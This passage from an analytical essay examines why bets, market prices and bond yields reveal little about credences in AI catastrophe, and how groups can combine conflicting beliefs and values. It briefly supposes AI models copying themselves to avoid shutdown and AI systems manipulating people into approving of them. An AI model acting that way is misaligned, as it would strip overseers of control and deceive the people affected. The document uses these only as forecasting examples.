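For each state, q(s)·v(s, x) = q(s)·[p(s)/q(s)]·u(s, x) = p(s)·u(s, x). Every term in the sum is unchanged, so every option has the same expected utility and the ranking stays the same. Choices therefore reveal only the product of probability and utility.

Choices among these policies do not even show that the woman wants her husband to recover. If we add a fixed amount to all her utilities in one state, every option's expected utility rises by the same amount, so her ranking stays the same. Insurance choices show how much she values extra money in each state, but not how good she considers the state itself.

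Suppose an analyst does a belief swap, replacing the woman's credence with a doctor's, which is 50%. If the analyst started from the first row of the table, the policy now has an expected gain of $40,000. If the analyst started from the third row, her credence was already 50% and she remains indifferent. Both rows fit all her choices, so a belief swap has no definite result until the analyst learns something about her beliefs or values from another source.

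### The letters between Aumann and Savage

Savage avoided the problem by giving each consequence the same utility in every state. Two of his axioms support this. One requires that a person who prefers one prize to another does so in every state they think possible. The other requires that the size of the prize does not affect which event they would rather bet on.

The mathematician Robert Aumann objected in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987. He imagined a Mr Smith whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Smith may have a clear opinion of her chances, but his bets will not reveal it if money would mean less to him without her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) considers four ways Smith might react to her death, assuming in each case that x dollars have a utility of x if she lives.

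| Smith's reaction if she dies | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His credence that she will die | Credence inferred by Savage's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| He becomes cautious | √x | 50% | None, because his bets are inconsistent |
| He gives up worldly goods | −x | 33% | None, because her death looks less likely than an impossible event |
| Nothing matters to him any more | The same for every x | 50% | 0% |
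| He enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 50% | 33% |

The cautious Smith would rather bet on his wife's survival when the prize is $100, but on her death when it is 25 cents. An observer who saw both choices could tell that something was wrong with the method. In the last two rows, however, Smith obeys all of Savage's axioms, and the observer infers a precise credence that is not Smith's. Consistent choices therefore do not show that the credences inferred from them are correct.

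Savage replied that Aumann had described the consequences too briefly. In Savage's fuller description, Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Smith can then value the two differently, but Savage's theory also requires him to rank an option that gives each consequence in every state. One such option gives him $50 and a successful operation even in the states where the operation fails. The philosophers Liu and Gaifman call this requirement "highly counterintuitive". Savage was willing to talk this way, though he admitted that it might seem grotesque to say he would not mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation. He agreed that the problem was serious but, as Tsakas recounts, he was willing to accept it until something better came along.

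### Dollars or yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990) that using Savage's method requires a choice even for people with no sick relatives, whose utility for money seems unlikely to depend on the state. Suppose a trader thinks a dollar will be worth 100, 125 or 150 yen next year. One ticket pays a dollar if the rate is 100, another if it is 125 and a third if it is 150, and she is indifferent between them.

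| Exchange rate | Credence if a dollar is always worth the same to her | Credence if a yen is always worth the same to her |
|---|---|---|
| 100 yen to the dollar | 33% | 41% |
| 125 yen to the dollar | 33% | 32% |
| 150 yen to the dollar | 33% | 27% |

Her choices satisfy the axioms in either currency. Because the exchange rate varies between states, a dollar and a yen cannot both have a constant value to her. An observer who assumes that "money" is worth the same in every state therefore has to choose which currency to treat this way. If she buys her groceries in dollars, the first column is probably closer to the truth, but her bets on the exchange rate would not reveal that.

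### Small bets and large stakes

Bruno de Finetti suggested keeping payments small when eliciting probabilities. An expert's attitude to risk hardly matters when only a few cents are at stake, so small payments remove much of the distortion in ordinary scoring rules. But Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, found that this works only if the expert's fortune, apart from those payments, is independent of the event.

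For example, Nora works for an AI company and owns shares in it. She will have $1 million if its next model succeeds and $250,000 if it does not, and her credence in success is 50%. Suppose an extra dollar is worth four times as much to her when she has a quarter of the wealth. An analyst offers her a note that pays $1 if the model succeeds. The most she should pay for it is

(0.5 × 1)/(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) = $0.20.

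The analyst would conclude that her credence is 20%. Cutting the payment to one cent would not help, because a cent is also worth four times as much to her if the model fails.

In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988), Kadane and Winkler compare notes of this kind with scoring rules and lotteries. All three methods give the true credence if each extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert. If it is not, but the expert has no other stake in the event, lotteries still work, and the other two methods work in the limit as the payments approach zero. If the expert does have such a stake, all three methods can mislead the analyst. With small prizes, Nora would also report 20% under a Brier score, and in a lottery she would be indifferent between winning a prize if the model succeeds and winning it if a probability wheel that is 20% red lands on red.

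Tsakas (2022) points out in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that stakes of this kind can also look like motivated reasoning. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both give each party a 50% chance of winning an election, but money is worth twice as much to each of them if their own party wins. Each will bet as though their own party had a 67% chance. An experimenter would think both were biased, although neither has a biased belief. The sports fans who stayed optimistic when researchers paid them for accuracy may have had the same reason to favour their teams, though many of them seemed to believe their predictions.

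### Repairs and what they assume

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed collecting preferences over hypothetical lotteries with stated probabilities. The woman with the paralysed husband could compare two lotteries, each giving him a 50% chance of recovery. The first pays her $10,000 if he recovers, and the second pays her $20,000 if he does not. If she finds them equally good, a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers as it is if he does not. Her own credence doesn't affect the comparison, because the lotteries specify the probabilities. The analyst can then return to the insurance policy and conclude that her credence in his recovery is 82%.

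This method assumes that she can set aside what she believes about her husband, and that she values money in each state the same way in hypothetical lotteries as in real choices. In the full method, she must also compare complete outcomes, such as "he recovers and I have nothing" and "he stays paralysed and I have $100". Baccelli calls these comparisons impossible choices because nobody can offer her either outcome. He thinks any complete solution must go beyond real choices in some way like this when the person cannot influence the event.

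The economist Jacques Drèze considered people who can influence the event they are betting on. An archer who would win $100 for missing a target can miss it on purpose, which usually makes a bet a poor measure of someone's beliefs. But the smallest prize that would tempt him to miss also shows how much he values hitting the target. Drèze used such information to separate probabilities from utilities. His approach works only if the person can affect the event, so it does not apply to Mr Smith, who can do nothing for his wife, or to an event that has already happened.

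Tsakas instead adds a second event, which he calls a *proxy*. Suppose the paralysed man joins a trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting a new drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he took, so her bets on the treatment are undistorted if the analyst makes them conditional on his health. Suppose they show that she would put the chance of the placebo at 20% if he recovered and 60% if he did not. Let r be her credence that he will recover in the trial. Since the overall chance of the placebo is 50%,

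0.2r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.5,

and r is 25%. The chance that he both takes the placebo and recovers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. Half of all patients get the placebo, so her credence that he would recover on the placebo is 10%. That is also her credence in his recovery without any trial, if the placebo has no effect.

The proxy has to be related to his recovery, and she has to update her beliefs consistently and have no stake in the treatment itself. If the drug had nasty side effects, for instance, she would care which treatment he took even after learning whether he had recovered. An analyst cannot confirm from her bets that she doesn't care, because the rescaling proof applies to the larger set of states too. But the analyst can choose a proxy that makes this assumption believable. When no trial is available, Tsakas suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted recovery but has a 50% chance of being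 a charlatan, and then using the doctor's competence as the proxy.

Robin Hanson proposes an insurance game that people play before they receive any relevant information. Once they have traded insurance and reached an equilibrium, they treat a lottery ticket as though it were worth the same to them in every state. Scoring rules that pay in lottery tickets can then elicit what they learn afterwards. Hanson assumes that everyone starts from the same known probabilities, so their later credences differ only because their information does. In the dispute over AI, however, the two sides have already seen most of each other's evidence, and many people on them seem to have started from very different probabilities.

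The last repair is to ask people what they believe. This works even for someone who would not care about any prize, but it relies on people knowing their own credences and reporting them honestly. The wording, the answer sheet and their own wishes can all sway their answers. Analysts can at least avoid one distortion by asking Nora "Which is more likely, the model succeeding or red?" rather than "Which would you rather bet on?", because the question about betting invites her to think about what a prize would be worth to her.

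### Extinction, great wealth and changed people

The third version of Mr Smith, to whom nothing matters after his wife's death, is the closest match for human extinction. Nobody can spend a prize after extinction, so a person would make the same choices among prizes whether they thought the risk was 0.12% or 20%. Several of the repairs fail for the same reason. A proxy, for example, works only if the person would still care about the bets after the catastrophe. Karni and Schmeidler's method can distinguish someone who expects not to care about prizes in a state from someone who thinks the state impossible, but it cannot give a complete set of credences for the former.

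A person can care a great deal about extinction even though money would be useless afterwards, and that concern affects choices that change the risk. But these choices also depend on the product of how likely the person thinks extinction is and how much they value avoiding it. Suppose Oscar would pay at most $1,000 for a programme that he thinks would cut the risk of extinction by a quarter. He might put the risk at 1% and value avoiding extinction at $400,000, or put it at 10% and value avoiding it at $40,000. If he knew that the programme would lower the risk by exactly one percentage point, we could infer that he values avoiding extinction at $100,000, but the amount he would pay would no longer depend on how high he thinks the risk is. The same problem arises when people say that an AI executive who keeps building cannot believe his own warnings. He might think the danger is small, or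 he might think it is large but would barely fall if he alone stopped.

Great wealth is a harder case in some ways, because money would still have some value, but nobody knows how much. Suppose Oscar is indifferent between 20 cents for certain in 2040 and a ticket that pays $1 in 2040 only if AI has made everyone very rich.

| Value of a dollar if AI has made everyone very rich | Oscar's credence that it will |
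|---|---|
| 10 times as much, because goods have become cheap | 2.4% |
| The same as otherwise | 20% |
| A tenth as much, because he already has nearly everything he wants | 71% |

Both effects could happen at once, and Oscar may never have thought about which would be larger. So we can infer little about his credence from the ticket until we ask him about life in such a world.

AI might also change what people want. In the pause treaty example, Hana gave comfortable life under AI rule a utility of 0.1. Suppose she expects that after ten years of it she would be content and give it 0.9. Her choices today cannot show how she would choose then, and it is a separate question whose values should count, those of the present Hana or the later one. The treaty raises her expected utility by 0.05 if she uses only her present values, but lowers it by 0.03 if she uses only her later ones. She would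 oppose the treaty if she gave her later values more than 62.5% of the weight.

How likely Hana is to become content under AI rule is a matter of belief, but how much that contentment should count is a matter of value and depends on what caused it. She might respect a change of mind that came from living under AI rule and thinking it over freely. But if the AI systems had trained people to approve of them, counting that approval in their favour would let them justify almost anything. Ignoring every later change would also be a mistake, since people often learn what is good for them by living differently. An analyst should therefore treat contentment from free reflection and contentment from manipulation as separate outcomes, and ask Hana for a probability and a utility for each.

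### Do people have separate beliefs at all?

The rescaling proof shows a limit on what an observer can learn from choices, but people may still have beliefs that are separate from their values. Similarly, someone who knows only that a rectangle has an area of 12 cannot tell whether its sides are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, even though the sides have definite lengths.

Some decision theorists think this comparison assumes what it needs to prove. On their view, a credence is just part of a convenient description of choices, and assuming that utility does not vary with the state is a convention for splitting the product of probability and utility into its two factors. Either column of the currency table predicts everything the trader will do with her tickets, so asking which column holds her "real" credences may be like asking whether a temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Baccelli describes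 a more thorough version of this response, which assigns a single value to each combination of state and consequence and never divides it. These values are enough to predict much of the behaviour that interests economists. People's unstable answers about AI also give this view some support, since someone whose estimate depends so heavily on the answer sheet may not have a definite credence.

On the other side, Tsakas points out that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's choices. An investor asks a property expert about house prices to guide her own investment, and does not care whether the expert will buy a house. Likewise, if Mrs Smith's husband were a surgeon, she might want his opinion of the operation. If he could tell her only the product of her chances and his love for her, without separating the two, that would help her little in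 deciding whether to have the operation.

Beliefs and values also change for different reasons. If Mr Smith learns that the surgeon's last 20 patients all survived, he becomes more confident about the operation without loving his wife any more or less. If he falls out of love with her, her chances do not change. An observer who sees only his bets at one moment cannot distinguish the two changes, but one who also hears his reasons usually can. A theorist who thinks credences are only a convention could answer that reasons and reports are just more behaviour. They may be, but the theorist then concedes that this wider behaviour contains evidence about beliefs that bets do not.

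The case for separate beliefs therefore seems stronger, at least where people can explain what evidence would change their minds. It is weaker for a member of the public who writes down one probability of extinction by 2100 without ever having thought about the question. An official deciding on a pause is in the same position as Mrs Smith. The official needs to know how dangerous the experts think AI is, and cannot infer this from their choices about where to work or what to buy without also asking what they value.

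## What bets and market prices can say about AI catastrophe

People who doubt the warnings about AI often tell pessimists to bet on their predictions. The blog Strange Loop Canon traces one version of this challenge to the economist Tyler Cowen and describes two common replies. Some pessimists say they did bet, by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and got rich. Others say they can't bet, because markets will always misjudge an event nobody can foresee. The winnings may also be worth very little after a catastrophe, a problem neither reply addresses.

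Suppose Farah can buy a claim that pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe. Her credence in catastrophe is p, and a dollar is worth m times as much to her in a catastrophe as it is otherwise. If she pays a price q and the catastrophe happens, she gains 1 − q dollars, each worth m. If it does not happen, she loses q dollars, each worth 1. The price is fair to her when pm(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which gives

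q = pm/(pm + 1 − p).

| Credence in catastrophe (p) | Value of a dollar in a catastrophe (m) | Fair price of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20 cents |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.25 cents |
| 0.25% | 1 | 0.25 cents |
| 2% | 10 | 17 cents |

The people in the second and third rows would pay the same price, so nobody could tell them apart by it, just as nobody could tell from insurance choices how likely a woman thought her husband was to recover. An official with Greg's values who took the price as a credence of 0.25% would let development proceed. The same official would favour a pause if they knew that Farah's credence was 20% and trusted her judgement.

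The last row describes a disaster that most people survive but that leaves them desperate for cash, so the price is far above the credence. For extinction, m is zero, so the fair price is zero too, no matter how likely Farah thinks extinction is.

### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI that nobody controls would end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth on that date.

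Yudkowsky got his $100 first because, if he is right, he won't be alive to spend it later. But paying him first turned the bet into a loan. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Sumner's question shows why the bet reveals so little. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from a bank at 3% above inflation, he should have preferred the loan whatever his credence in doom, because he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of the $200 he owes under the bet, and in either case only if the world survived. If Caplan would otherwise have saved his $100 at 2% above inflation, he should have preferred the bet, again whatever his credence, because his savings would reach only $129 by 2030 and would also be useless to him if the world had ended. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest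 rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

If Yudkowsky has no cheaper way to borrow, whether he should take the bet depends on p, his credence in doom, and k, the value to him of a dollar in 2017 relative to an inflation-adjusted dollar in 2030 if the world survives. He gains on average when k is greater than 2(1 − p). If he values the two dollars equally, his credence must be above 50%. If he needs cash in 2017 and k is 1.5, it need only be above 25%. If k is 2, he should take the bet even if he thinks doom is almost impossible. A pessimist might have a high k because they want to spend the money on preventing the catastrophe.

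Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. If savings return 2%, the bet is worse for Caplan than saving when he thinks the chance of never being paid is more than about 35%. One commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's credit risk was related to his fears about AI. Someone convinced that the world will end soon may see little reason to keep savings for 2030.

Yudkowsky had another motive that formulas for a fair price leave out. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost a bet, so he wanted Caplan to be the one betting on human survival. He wrote in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the probability.

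In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at more than 18% a year above inflation. That rate makes his choice harder to explain by a mild preference for having money now, although he may also have wanted to take a public stand.

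Caplan added that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of dying by 2030. But someone who puts the chance at 20% sees an 80% chance of having to repay the debt. On Yudkowsky's terms, that person should borrow only if k is above 1.6, and k falls as they borrow more, because they buy what they want most first. The lack of heavy borrowing is therefore weak evidence against a credence of 20%.

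### Prediction markets on extinction

In a prediction market, traders can buy "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens by a certain date, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it does not. A trader who cares only about what the money will buy should pay nothing for a "yes" share in human extinction, because they would not be alive to collect. Purchases of "no" shares might still be informative, since those buyers can collect if they are right.

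In a market on human extinction, a "no" share pays only if humanity survives, and the same is true of a government bond. Suppose a bond pays 4% a year, the market closes in four years, and the exchange pays no interest on traders' money. A dollar in four years is worth about 85 cents today, so a trader should pay at most about 85 cents for a "no" share, whether they think the risk of extinction is 0.1% or 50%. Selling "yes" shares for less than about 15 cents would earn them less than the bond. A few people could therefore hold the "yes" price at 10 cents, as a joke or a protest, without giving anyone a good reason to trade against them.

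Andrews and Farboodi prove a general version of this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026). When two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in futures where money still has some value, because the chance that money becomes worthless cancels out.

Traders who bet play money don't forgo interest, but the main problem remains. A trader who wants a high rank should still bet against extinction, because rankings will matter only if people survive.

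A claim that pays out to survivors is easier to trade because the winner can collect and spend the money. One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. But Yudkowsky might have accepted because he thought humanity would almost certainly not survive such an AI, or because he doubted that anyone would build it in his lifetime.

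### Why doom and boom should both raise interest rates

Investors' expectations about AI may affect the price of government bonds, even though the bonds' terms don't mention any catastrophe. In a forum post in early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates would rise if people expected either extinction or very rapid growth soon.

Suppose people come to believe that AI may well kill everyone within ten years. Saving for retirement then seems less worthwhile, so they save less. Borrowers have to compete for a smaller supply of savings, and the interest rate rises. If people instead expect AI to make them ten times richer, an extra dollar will matter less to them then, so they also save less or borrow against their future income, and the rate rises for the same reason.

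Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule,

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. The term ρ covers impatience and the chance of dying, and σ measures how much people dislike being poorer at one time than at another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Some evidence supports both halves of the argument. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a study of people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years. Those who learned early that they had the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college, a form of saving for the future. Using forecasts from up to 89 countries, the economists also found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point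 on average. But expected growth explained only a small part of the changes in rates.

At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real interest rate was only 1.6%. Three economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong. If the markets were wrong, people who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise. A bet on rates pays off when other investors change their minds, which may happen before any extinction, whereas nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on extinction itself.

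Low real interest rates are better evidence against an early catastrophe than against a high P(doom). If all investors expected a 20% risk of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, their belief would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the real rate. If they expected the same 20% risk within ten years, it would add about 2.2 points. The 30-year rate rose by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022, so an observer could easily miss a 0.3-point effect.

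High rates would be hard to interpret too. In each row of this table, impatience alone contributes 1%, and the real rate is 5%.

| Dislike of uneven living standards (σ) | Expected growth | Chance of extinction each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 0 |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |

Investors in the first two rows differ in both their values and their beliefs about growth. Investors in the third row expect no boom but think humanity has about an 18% chance of dying out within ten years.

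### When expecting growth does not raise rates

The simple rule treats growth as certain. If investors are unsure, they save more as a precaution, and the rule becomes

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V,

where V is the variance of growth. Suppose σ is 2 and AI raises expected growth by one percentage point, which adds two points to the rate. If AI also makes growth much less predictable, so that its standard deviation goes from 2% to 10%, precautionary saving takes away 1.9 points. An investor could therefore expect AI to change the economy greatly while the rate hardly moved. Disasters that people survive can also lower rates, because people want savings to live on afterwards.

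The rule also doesn't account for differences between people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. In the model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. People who buy safe bonds may end up poorer, so they have more reason to save. Chow and colleagues had answered an earlier objection about inequality by arguing that the richest investors have the most influence on prices, but this reply is weaker if those investors mostly buy shares.

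Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept that the form matters. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may be worth as much to people after they become richer as it was before. Expected growth would then not raise interest rates, although fear of extinction still would.

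Many other things also affect interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) mention a Federal Reserve governor who argued that tariffs and other fiscal policies were strongly pushing down the underlying rate. In a March 2026 interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

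### Bond yields around new AI models

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. They measured changes in the yields on American government bonds (the annual return to someone who buys at the current price) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They then compared these changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

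Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Random dates produced a result this extreme only about 4% of the time when the test covered 15 trading days on either side, after correcting for testing many bonds. With 30 days on either side, the figure was about 13%, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

The economists also divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier but did not change significantly around the other 13. One possible reason is that even around those 13, the forecast probability that AI would match human intelligence by 2040 rose slightly on average.

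By the Ramsey rule, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi calculated that, to explain the fall, each release would have had to lower expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the total would be about 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome, which they found surprisingly large. An "extreme outcome" could be either extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, so even a correct figure would not show which of the two investors had come to think less likely.

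Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. One is Maresca's model, and another is that AI enriches people who already save much of their income, and they put some of the extra money into bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that growth would bring in much more tax and make the government's debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which would probably have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

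Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that bond yields fell around releases of proprietary models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Faster AI progress alone would not explain why yields moved in opposite directions.

The evidence suggests that investors take large economic effects from AI seriously. But it can't be used to estimate how likely they think catastrophe is, because the same fall in yields could reflect hope, fear about wages, or reduced worry about extinction.

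Company spending is also weak evidence of how likely firms' owners think extinction is. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending implies high hopes for growth, but it reveals little about the owners' views on extinction because profits would be worth nothing to them afterward.

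### Questions that prices can answer

Prices are most useful for events that happen soon and barely change the value of money, such as Congress requiring a waiting period before companies deploy new models, or a particular model passing a published test by June. If a dollar is worth between 0.9 and 1.1 times as much when the event happens, someone with a credence of 20% should pay between 18 and 22 cents for the claim. The value of a dollar would change more for an employee like Nora, whose wealth depends on her company's next model, but traders without such a stake can outbid her.

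Longer bets on the economy are harder to interpret. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, one way for Karnofsky to win $5,000 is for world output to reach at least four times a baseline level by the end of 2044. He could collect the money, but he would probably be much richer by then and value it less. If he won because of an economic disaster instead, he might value it more. The bet covers both outcomes, so an observer can't correct for just one of these effects.

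Market prices can also provide part of what people need to discuss a crux. Blake and Yael, from the Forecasting Research Institute's example, disagreed about whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Money would be worth about the same just after such a finding, so an actively traded market could give them a reasonable probability for it. They would still have to ask each other how much the finding would change their estimates of extinction, because no trader could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

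## Combining the beliefs and values of people who disagree

Blake and Yael can end their conversation still disagreeing, but a legislature or a company board has to make a decision. If it uses the obvious method of averaging its members' probabilities, averaging their utilities, and choosing the option with the highest expected utility, it can reject an option that every member prefers.

Suppose Petra and Rafael have to decide whether their country should pause AI development. Petra thinks a pause would probably leave the state in control of AI, and she welcomes that. Rafael fears state control but thinks it unlikely. Both assign a utility of 0 to proceeding.

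| | Credence that a pause leads to state control | Utility of a pause if it does | Utility of a pause if it does not | Expected utility of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 90% | +1 | −5 | +0.4 |
| Rafael | 10% | −5 | +1 | +0.4 |
| Average | 50% | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Petra and Rafael both want a pause, but averaging their beliefs and values favors proceeding. A better forecast would not change this, because the average utility is −2 whether or not the state takes control. If each person's beliefs get the same weight as their values, the group pauses only when one person gets more than about 96% of the weight.

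Averaging also assumes that one point on Petra's scale matters as much as one point on Rafael's. We can't check this from their choices, since Rafael would choose the same way if all his utilities were doubled. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) rescales utilities so that each person's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart. The utilities can then be added, but someone who cares intensely about the outcomes counts no more than someone who barely cares.

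### Why other averages fail too

Under the *Pareto principle*, a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) combines this principle with three other conditions: the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, its values depend only on their values, and it adopts any belief they all share. The paper proves that a group can meet all four conditions only by always taking its probabilities from the same member.

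In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved related results for a single group in which the members and the observer who combines their preferences all obey Savage's axioms. Weak versions of the Pareto principle again lead to dictatorship. No way of combining the members' preferences satisfies a stronger version, which also requires the group to prefer an option that one member prefers and nobody else opposes. These results require the members' beliefs or values to be diverse enough that no member's can be written as a weighted combination of the others'. Without that condition, a group may be able to avoid dictatorship.

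With two people, the proof is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be their credences in some event, and u₁ and u₂ their utilities, with proceeding set at 0. Let p₀ and u₀ be the group's. If the group respects unanimity, its expected utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, with weights a₁ and a₂. For outcomes that are certain, this means that u₀ = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂. For outcomes that follow only if the event happens, it means that p₀u₀ = a₁p₁u₁ + a₂p₂u₂. Together these give

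a₁(p₀ − p₁)u₁ + a₂(p₀ − p₂)u₂ = 0.

If neither person's utilities are a multiple of the other's, both terms must be zero. But p₀ cannot equal both p₁ and p₂, so one person's weight must be zero, and the group ignores that person.

The proof assumes that the group values a given outcome the same in every state of the world. Mongin dropped this assumption in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* (1998). A group with state-dependent utility can average Petra's and Rafael's expected utilities, get +0.4, and pause. This is equivalent to giving state control a 50% probability and putting 90% of the weight on Petra's values if it happens and 90% on Rafael's if it does not, so each of them would have more influence in the future they expected.

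Mongin had a low opinion of this solution because it means the group's choices no longer determine its credences. To determine them, he used a method devised by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, based on what people would prefer if they held stated probabilities. This brought back the dictatorship result, but only for events where the members' values differed enough.

Letting people give ranges of probabilities does not help Petra and Rafael much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, explains that a group can then respect everyone's preferences only if all the ranges overlap. If people also consider some probabilities within their range more plausible than others, there must be one that they all find most plausible. If Petra says 80% to 95% and Rafael says 5% to 20%, their ranges do not overlap, so the group would still have to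 ignore one of them.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, weakened the Pareto principle instead. They require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when its members also agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They proved that a group meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Petra and Rafael both prefer a pause but disagree about the probability of state control, so the condition doesn't require the group to pause. The group may average their probabilities and utilities and proceed.

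### Spurious unanimity

Gilboa and colleagues defend the weaker principle with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to dying, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. So both prefer to fight, although their beliefs cannot both be right. Mongin had called this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

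Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to end their traditional way of life, and they welcome that. The rest expect only a little more convenience, and would hate to lose the old ways. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that this gives an outside organisation no reason to pay for it. In his view a preference matters only because of the reasons behind it, and here the two groups disagree about both what the bridge will do and whether losing the old ways would be good.

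People can even be spuriously unanimous when nobody knows enough to have a precise credence. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes two politicians who both think the chance of some event is between 20% and 80%. A reform gives one of them +30 if the event happens and −70 if it does not, and gives the other the reverse. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform has positive expected utility for each of them at one end of the range. Yet their average utility from the reform is −20 whether or not the event happens. So if nobody on a committee can rule out that a pause would be good, that is not much of a reason to pause.

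The best argument for overriding Petra and Rafael is that both can see in advance that one of them will gain 1 and the other lose 5. They disagree only about who will lose. But anyone who overrides them acts on a credence of 50% and a utility of −2, which neither of them holds. Mongin does not claim that spurious unanimity is a reason to do the opposite of what people want. He also distinguishes preferences from votes, and doubts that spurious agreement undermines a democracy's right to carry out what its citizens decide. That right seems a good reason for officials to respect a unanimous vote, but they shouldn't cite the vote as evidence that the policy is wise. The two gentlemen risk only their own lives, whereas a pause affects many people who never agreed to it.

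Mongin extends his objection to cases where everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose two legislators know that a pause would protect programmers' jobs and reduce technology companies' profits. Both support it, but each wants the effect that the other regrets. Mongin would call their agreement spurious too. This goes too far, because both legislators would get what they expected and still be glad of the pause, whereas either Petra or Rafael is bound to be disappointed.

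A coalition for or against a pause can therefore include people with very different reasons, as long as no member hopes for an outcome that another fears. Someone who opposes a pause because AI seems safe can work comfortably with someone who thinks AI is dangerous but expects China to take the lead. Petra and Rafael's coalition is much more fragile. She supports a pause only while her credence in state control is above 83%, and he does only while his is below 17%. If evidence brought them to the same figure, at least one of them would stop supporting a pause, and both would if the figure were between 17% and 83%. This would give the coalition's leaders a reason to avoid discussing how likely state control is.

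### Beliefs inside the outcomes

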